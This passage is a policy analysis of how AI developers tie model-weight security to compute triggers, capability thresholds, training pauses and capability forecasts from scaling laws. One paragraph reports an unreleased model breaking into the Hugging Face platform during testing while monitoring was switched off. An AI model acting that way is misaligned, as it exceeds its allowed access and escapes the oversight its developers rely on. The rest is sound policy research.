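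In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4× interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It explained that the shorter schedule had forced teams to evaluate models frequently at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. It counted fine-tuning and similar gains in calendar time because it had no metric for them. The new rule called for a comprehensive assessment after a 4× increase on tests in risky fields or six months of accumulated improvements. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the company could also limit further training to less than another 4× until stronger safeguards were in place.

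The 2024 policy also used effective compute to decide which training to pause. If a model turned out to need stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause pretraining of any other model that reached at least the same effective compute. This rule links a measurement to the protection of weights unusually directly, but it applies only after a model is found to need stronger security. By then, that model's weights may have spent months under weaker protection.

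Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective that May, still included the 4× and six-month triggers, but the version that took effect in July 2026 does not. In that version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. A similar duty applies within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

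Anthropic attributes the wider February 2026 rewrite of its policy to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. That is a reason to make fewer unconditional promises about safeguards, but it has little to do with how often a company should test. Anthropic also gives a reason more relevant to that question, which is that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

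Google similarly aimed, in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), to evaluate its models every time effective compute grew 6× and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that 6× corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. This fits the formula for training compute, since multiplying both parameters and data by about 2.4 gives 6× the operations. The early warning tests had to be easy enough that a model would pass them before it came within 6×, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability.

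Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for assessing a new frontier model before its first external deployment. Google repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has new capabilities or "material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Staff decide this by examining post-trained versions of the model, using its size, origin and benchmark scores. No fixed multiple triggers a reassessment. Google may also test more often if progress is fast enough to make its safety buffer inadequate.

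The newer wording lets a company respond to a surprising result that a fixed multiple would miss. It also avoids false precision, because the multiplier is so uncertain. But it is less suited to weight security, since a developer can calculate from its plans whether a run will exceed 4× but can only guess whether the model will be "significantly more capable." Most of the new triggers also depend on deployment or on a finished round of post-training, by which time the weights have existed for weeks or months. Google does say it applies security throughout a model's life and sometimes before the model reaches a dangerous level. A developer could keep a numerical trigger for planned runs and use the broader wording for finished models.

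### Comparing a model with the frontier

The clauses above mostly compare a company's new model with its own earlier ones. A trigger can also depend on what the rest of the industry has built, as in the AI Diffusion rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models (those with private weights) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models with openly published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before most of its requirements were due to apply.

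The exemption makes sense because a government gains little by guarding a model, and a thief gains little by stealing it, if anyone can download a better one. The threshold for exemption also moves without new legislation as better models become available to download.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which forecast rapid growth in the number of models above fixed thresholds, also considered a different moving threshold. It covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. They expect it to capture a nearly constant number of new models, about 14 to 16 each year from 2025 to 2028. This solves the administrative problem of a rule that spreads to hundreds of models, but the level of danger from the covered models could still change.

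A capability index would allow models to be compared by performance. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues with different units. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. It predicts the model's score as σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because some models are tested on several benchmarks, the method can rank two models that were never tested on the same one.

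On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. A developer could set a trigger at half a unit above the best open-weight model, a lead of about eleven months. The index cannot score a model before it is trained, but the formula used to estimate algorithmic progress gives a rough forecast. For a run with 5× the compute of a model from a year earlier, the expected gain is 0.168 × ln(5) + 0.297, or about 0.57 units. The figures from each of the three Llama generations give nearly the same forecast, because those with a smaller effect from compute have a larger one from algorithms. The forecast therefore varies less than the efficiency multiplier if compute grows at the usual rate. For an unusually large or small run, the forecast depends more on how progress is divided between compute and algorithms.

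An index is too coarse to reliably separate the top models. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. A single number also hides specialization, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to find software flaws. The benchmarks probably overrepresent mathematics and reasoning, too. An index can show that a planned model will probably be well ahead of what is freely available, but tests of particular skills are needed to judge which attackers would want it.

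### When the frontier rises

A relative trigger can reduce the protection of a model that has not changed. Suppose the largest run to date used 2 × 10^26 operations, and a rule protects every model trained with at least a tenth of that. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is covered. If the largest run grows 5× over the next year, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the model is no longer covered. The model is still as capable as before, and better tools may let a thief do more with its weights.

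Whether this is a mistake depends on who can use the stronger models. If anyone can download a model that is better at the dangerous task, theft of the older one adds little harm, so it makes little sense to spend money protecting it. If the stronger models are closed and well guarded, an attacker without access to them still gains something new by stealing the older one. The AI Diffusion rule's comparison with open models was sounder in this respect than a comparison with the largest training run anywhere. But a developer should compare the specific skills that made protection necessary, since an open model can match a closed one on average and still be much worse at designing a weapon.

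Anthropic has changed how it accounts for other developers' models when deciding what protection its own models need. In 2023, it excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for judging danger, to avoid a "race to the bottom." It still allowed for lower protection if defenses improved or dangerous information became easier to find. By October 2024, it had added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small, but promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The 2026 policy allows the company to justify going ahead partly by the risks other developers' models already pose. The company must also discuss the absolute level of risk, and if the comparison plays a major role in the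 decision, the board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Google's 2026 framework extends the comparison to security itself, allowing Google to judge its protection of a model adequate if it matches or exceeds the security that others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. This may be reasonable for one company, because a determined thief would steal the most weakly guarded of several similar models. But if every developer adopted the same test, all of them could pass it while remaining at SL2, even as their models became more dangerous.

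One remedy is to use a baseline from a fixed date. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic measured help with weapons against what an attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The 2026 policy similarly uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. Later advances at the frontier cannot weaken that comparison, although it becomes harder to make as people forget how much they could do without newer tools.

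A developer at the frontier also has no outside model to use as a reference. If its own run is the largest, a trigger for runs within a factor of ten of the largest will always apply, but that does not help it choose between SL3 and SL4. It can measure how much capability has jumped since its previous model, but the size of the jump does not show whether the new model is dangerous. It may not know that it is in front, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

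Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies. Even when it does apply, the lead only establishes that the duty exists. To decide how much security is enough, the company still has to describe what a thief could do with the model.

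## Can security be tied to capabilities that have not yet been measured?

Before a training run, a developer can decide what level of protection each capability would require. It can't test for those capabilities until it has a model, and by then it also has weights that someone could steal. Capability thresholds therefore help a developer decide how strong protection should be, but protection that depends on them tends to come late.

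### How a capability threshold works

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, draw on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to set out the if-then rule behind these policies. If a measure of risk reaches a set value, a measure of protection must reach a matching value. For theft of weights, the rule has four steps:

1. Describe an ability that would make a stolen copy dangerous.
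2. Work out who would use it, and name the protection that would keep those people out.
3. Test each model for the ability.
4. If the model has the ability, put the protection in place before going further, and pause if that is impossible.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 shows how the first two steps fit together. One threshold covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. For these models, the company recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. A higher threshold covers models that would let a well-funded team develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists otherwise needed. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, so Anthropic thinks keeping it out would probably require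 security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic could not have separated these two cases by the amount of compute used in training.

The second step also depends on how the harm would come about. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard, its current set of controls against theft, is meant to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals than through theft. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The exclusion therefore depends on the assumption that few employees could steal the weights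 and even fewer would want to.

### Describing an ability precisely enough to test it

Some abilities turn out to need less protection than a company expected. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3, and called only for further tests and faster preparation.

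Other thresholds are hard even to define. Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities were improving at twice the normal rate, or it expected them to, and automation was a plausible reason. If effective compute normally grows 9× a year, twice that rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 9² = 81×. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that it has been hard to put into practice. In February, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

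Few companies set numerical thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies they reviewed at 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds, since most rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is more specific. It is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But a developer can only observe this after using the model in its own research for months, and the weights need protection throughout that time.

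A company can also drop a threshold that has become inconvenient. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

### The result comes after the weights exist

In the earlier timeline, a developer that waited for tests of the finished model before moving to SL3 left its weights at SL2 for ten to sixteen months after the run began. A threshold that depends on those tests causes the same delay, and making the tests more accurate would not shorten it.

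A policy can require protections to be in place before training, internal use or release. Release is a sensible deadline for protections against misuse by customers, because filters on requests matter only once outsiders can send them. A model's weights can be stolen as soon as the first checkpoint is saved, so protections against theft have to be in place before training to cover the weights from the start.

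Safeguards that depend on an estimate of a model's capabilities can fail if the estimate is too low. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during testing. OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Nobody stole the weights, but security that depends on a capability estimate could fail in the same way and leave the most dangerous models with too little protection.

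### What the companies' policies require

The table compares the main policies. "High" and "Critical" are the two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

| Policy | Protection for weights | When it is due | If it is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | ASL-3 controls above certain thresholds | Before training or deploying a model that could cause catastrophic harm | Do not train or deploy |
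| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least ASL-3 for its own models; about SL4 recommended to the industry at two thresholds | No general deadline before training | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Detailed controls at High, much less detail at Critical | During development at Critical | Halt further development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | Assessment before first external release, with some security earlier | No clear, binding commitment to halt |

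Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry apply about SL4 security to models that substitute for scarce weapons expertise and to models that automate research. For the first group, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For the second, it plans to complete research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and to log and analyze all critical AI development activity. It says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry recommendations. Anthropic could therefore train a model that crosses either threshold, secure its weights below SL4 and still comply with its policy.

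Anthropic has also stopped listing the controls it will need at future levels because it found such lists "overly rigid." It prefers to specify the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover. This leaves room for better defenses but gives engineers less to build in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 controls, including approval by several people before anyone could reach the weights and decoy copies to expose intruders. Engineers can start work from a list like that before any model has crossed a threshold. RAND's SL4 benchmark could fill the gap if the company decides to work toward it early enough.

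OpenAI's framework comes closer to the right deadline because, at the Critical level, it requires safeguards while a model is still in development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity, on September 1, 2026, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. However, Stelling and colleagues found that the framework described security controls in detail for High but not for Critical. Detail matters most at the Critical level, where the measures probably take longest to build.

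In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the models the company was building. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, so the first review comes after at least some training. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation, including network barriers that cut the whole training cluster off from the internet. The company built these barriers to keep models in, but they should also make it harder for a thief to get weights out. Their advantage over controls that start only once a model reaches a threshold is that they apply before anyone has measured the model.

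Google DeepMind has matched capabilities to RAND's security levels more directly than the others. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, describes a version of Google DeepMind's framework that recommends roughly SL4 once AI research needs almost no human involvement, and SL3 slightly below that point. It also notes that Google repeatedly calls these levels recommendations and gives few details of how it would reach them. If management treated the levels as targets, a security team would still know years ahead what to work toward.

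### What the 2025 review found about weight protection

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. For the security of model weights, they gave one score for how clearly a company stated the protection it was aiming for and another for how well it described the measures it would use.

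Few companies scored well on both their security targets and the measures for meeting them. Meta scored 75 percent for stating how secure its weights would be at each capability level, but 10 percent for describing the measures. OpenAI scored 10 percent and 40 percent, respectively. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had the highest score for targets, at 90 percent. Amazon had the highest for measures, at 74 percent, with nearly three pages of detail that included its encryption standards. Microsoft was second for measures, at 49 percent, while xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored zero. A developer planning ahead needs both parts, because its engineers have to know which attackers to defend against and what to build.

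There was even less evidence that the measures would work. Amazon scored 50 percent for using formal methods (mathematical checks) to verify some of its controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25 percent for testing theirs, and eight others scored 10 percent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify that security was sufficient, and each scored 25 percent.

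These scores measure written commitments, as the review acknowledges, so a company that ignored its own detailed document would score higher than one with excellent security and a short document. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's high score with some caution. The review covered Anthropic's policy of May 2025. The rewrite has since added a rough target of SL4 and removed the general promise to pause, so a new review might well raise one of Anthropic's scores and lower another.

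### Using an early proxy

A proxy is an easier measurement that stands in for the ability a developer cares about. Microsoft uses leading indicators, which are early signs that a model may be approaching a dangerous ability and needs a closer look. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, uses a benchmark score as an early proxy. Such tests are easy enough to run often, and a developer can set the trigger well below the level that worries it. But both approaches require a model that can be tested, so they can prompt new protection during training at the earliest. They help most if a developer applies them to its current model and treats a high score as a reason to strengthen security before the next run.

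In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a proxy that could apply earlier. They want developers to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit based on perplexity and other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. A developer can estimate a planned run's loss from small trial runs, so it could check the run against a perplexity limit before starting.

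Pachocki has conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in their ability to break into computers, and that ability would attract certain thieves. The proposal's first set of criteria focuses on whether people can monitor what models do, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

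A US order of June 2026 uses a classified cyber benchmark as its trigger. Tuning a model to a secret test is harder than tuning it to a public one, and a cyber benchmark is closer to a dangerous ability than perplexity is. But a developer without access to the benchmark cannot run it on small models to estimate a planned model's score. A score can also bring a model under the order without indicating whether its weights need SL3 or SL4, which is what a security team most needs to know.

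### If the protection is not ready

Anthropic originally made a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and it repeated this commitment in May 2025. Because the commitment covered training, it dealt with the timing problem in principle, but in practice the company would have had to know in advance that a planned model would be that dangerous.

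In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until it could match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise covers a model that helps with novel weapons but cannot automate research, although Anthropic recommends security of about SL4 for that model too. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

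The company's reason is that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace of development. For theft, this argument depends on how far ahead a developer is. If several companies hold similar models, a thief can take the worst-guarded one, and a pause by one company removes only one target. If a single company is well ahead, only its weights offer the new ability, so a delay prevents much more harm. The condition about leading is therefore easier to defend for weight security than it might be for other risks. But a company that keeps training to stay ahead loses much of its lead if a rival steals the new weights, so competition is also a reason to secure them first.

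One objection to the change, made by Nathan Calvin and relayed by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of costly choices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model. Those choices are evidence of the company's intentions, but they don't replace a rule that others can hold it to.

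*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland accepts that the United States' lead over China is too small for slowing down alone to make the risk very small, and he expects that an international agreement will probably be necessary. He thinks a pause would give more time and show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The main disagreement is over whether rivals would respond to a pause by negotiating or by trying to overtake the United States.

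Most company frameworks leave the question open. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, only four scored as high as 50 percent for a commitment to halt development, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. Even the best commitments had gaps. Meta would stop development only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, and xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

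Companies have nevertheless delayed training voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time." Anthropic will extend the delay if it is still dissatisfied in January, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The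 company is thus requiring protection before training, based on what it expects the model to be able to do.

A six-week delay gives a developer time to finish some security improvements it has already begun. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. But six weeks is too short to move up a security level from scratch, since RAND allows six to twelve months for SL3. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a pause long enough for that upgrade could use up the whole lead.

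Outsiders also can do little to check that a delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural break between runs. One partial check is that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

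A law could address both the doubts about verification and the disadvantage of pausing alone. Amodei proposes that developers assess security risks before they begin training a frontier model, and that authorities be able to block training or deployment if the model's security does not match its capability level, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI's leaders similarly argue that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind competitors. But to block a training run before it starts, an authority would need a credible forecast of the model's capabilities, because nobody could test the model yet.

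## How well can a model's capabilities be forecast before it is trained?

A developer can forecast a planned model's loss quite accurately and its overall performance on standard tests fairly well. Forecasts of a specific ability, such as breaking into computers, are much less reliable, though security teams need these forecasts most. They can still be useful if the developer knows roughly how wrong they may be, because the size of the likely error affects how much protection the model needs.

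### From compute to loss

A scaling law, like the curves used to compare two training recipes in the section on effective compute, relates a model's loss *L* to its training compute *C*: *L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α). The loss falls towards a floor *E* as compute grows. To forecast a run, a developer fits the curve to several small models trained with the planned recipe and reads off the loss at the planned compute.

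Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction. If α is 0.154, one of the values given earlier, that fraction is 30 percent. If a small model's loss is 1.0 above the floor, the loss of a model trained with ten times the compute would be 0.70 above it, and with 10,000 times the compute it would be 0.24 above. A fuller version of the law, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, has separate terms for parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*). Developers need it when they train a small model on an unusually large amount of text to make it cheap to run.

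The best-known test of such a forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve relating loss to compute, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI made it shortly after the run began, which would be too late for choosing a level of security. But it used no results from the run, so a developer could make a similar forecast earlier.

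The trial models also take little compute. A ten-thousandth of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example is 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a week's work for 19 A100 chips at their rated speed. The results could be ready by month 6 of the earlier timeline if researchers have settled the recipe by then. If they change the data or the design afterwards, the curve may no longer apply.

### From loss to a task

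To choose between SL3 and SL4, a developer has to infer from the predicted loss which tasks the model will be able to do.

OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, so that pass rates climb towards 100 percent. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four of the other five, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

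OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models rarely or never solve them, and very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. These problems are the most relevant to security, since dangerous tasks are also likely to be ones that small models rarely or never solve. Yet a low pass rate can be enough for a thief who can check automatically whether an attempt worked. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

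Even ordinary multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On the science test it used as its main illustration, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to 40 percent when the paper compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other listed answers, as a multiple-choice score has to, and fell further when it counted each answer simply as right or wrong. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

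A model that gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4 will answer correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the three wrong answers, but not if it puts more than 0.4 on one of them. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that errors in these predictions do not cancel out across many questions. Grading with partial credit did not restore the lost correlation.

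Few dangerous tasks are multiple-choice, so this exact mechanism may not apply to them. But their scores too are probably harder to forecast the more steps there are between the model's raw probabilities and the final score.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a simple curve links loss to task performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

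The result can also depend on how researchers set up the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. One collection seemed better on a test of conversation when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code. A test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In one case, a trend seemed to be missing because the models' losses were too close together.

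The 39 percent figure comes from a single set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome the difficulties. A developer that controls its own data and test format will probably forecast more accurately than someone combining public results. But a curve that holds for one task may not hold for another, so the developer should check the curve for each dangerous ability separately.

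*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that careful choice of metrics reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. It also describes earlier work in which loss tracked ability across changes in model scale and design, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Companies train on different data, which is another problem for the shared perplexity limit that OpenAI's leaders have proposed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost identical loss can differ substantially in task performance.

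*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of publicly available models. Across 66 tasks, its average error in predicting accuracy was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. The network extrapolates from a model's scores earlier in training, so it is more useful during a run than before one. Its error on a single task can also be much larger than the average.

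*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) forecasts the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average. This suits security better, because a thief can choose the most effective way to use a stolen model. The paper also notes that post-training can shift scores substantially at the same pretraining compute, so a forecast based on pretraining alone may be too low.

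### Forecasting from the scores of other models

A developer can get more data for its forecast by using models that other companies have already trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A single measure of general capability explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and three measures together explained about 97 percent.

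Within each family, general capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. Once Ruan and colleagues knew a model's position on the three measures, though, they could use the same curve for every family to predict its score on a new task. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the capability measures for many existing models from their benchmark scores.
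2. Fit an S-shaped curve from those measures to the scores on the task of interest.
3. For a planned model, extrapolate the capability measures from earlier models in the same family, and read the task score from the curve.

To test the second step, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models. The predictions held up on four tasks where earlier researchers had described performance as jumping suddenly with scale, and they were much better than predictions from compute alone. The team also used data from models that scored clearly lower than GPT-4 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent. Programming skill had a large weight in those predictions.

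This is encouraging, but the test on agents checked predictions for only two models on one benchmark and one model on the other. More importantly, Ruan and colleagues already had the stronger models' scores on standard benchmarks. A developer planning a run must forecast those scores first, which adds another source of error. The third step also assumes that the new model belongs to the same family as the old ones, which may not be true after a major change to the training recipe.

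### Sudden jumps in ability

Sudden jumps in capability are a serious problem for security planning because results from smaller models don't predict them. Researchers disagree about how many jumps are real. Ruan and colleagues argue that some only look sudden because earlier studies plotted too few models. When they plotted dozens, performance on the same tasks followed a smooth but steep curve, and they could often predict where it would rise by using models that scored only slightly better than chance. Lourie and colleagues reply that a different metric smooths out some jumps but not all.

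A steep rise can also come from steady progress if a task has many steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80 percent of the time succeeds in 11 percent of its attempts. At 90 percent per step it succeeds in 35 percent, and at 95 percent in 60 percent. A developer that tests small models only on the whole attack may see almost no successes until models are close to having the ability. Testing each step separately can give earlier warning, because models may gradually get better at finding a flaw or writing a piece of attack code while still failing at the full attack.

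Some changes in trend are harder to foresee. In OpenAI's report, performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect fell as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A new training method can also change the trend across a whole field. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 2 percent when a forecasting survey opened and 24 percent after OpenAI announced o3. No scaling law fitted to earlier models would have predicted o3's improvement in reasoning.

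### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts that others could check within a year. They first tested six methods on 38 existing models, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a general measure, such as the Elo rating that a public website calculates from users' preferences between two answers.

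The methods' typical errors ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The best method used release date to predict the general capability measure of Ruan and colleagues, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score. For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo as the intermediate measure because Elo ratings are public for nearly all leading models. That method had an error of 9.5 points. Release date predicted slightly better than compute in the best methods, probably because it also reflects better algorithms. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

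In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published low and high forecasts for January 2026. The low forecast assumed simple tools around the model, and the high one assumed the best tools and prompts reported at the time. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* describes a separate survey in which people predicted scores at the end of 2025. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the actual scores listed by Epoch AI.

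| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench was 6 points too high. On Cybench, the test closest to what an attacker would want, the high forecast was 16 points too low and the survey median was 20 points too low. The survey's forecast for RE-Bench was much more accurate than the formula's, which was based on results from testers who made little effort to draw out the models' full ability.

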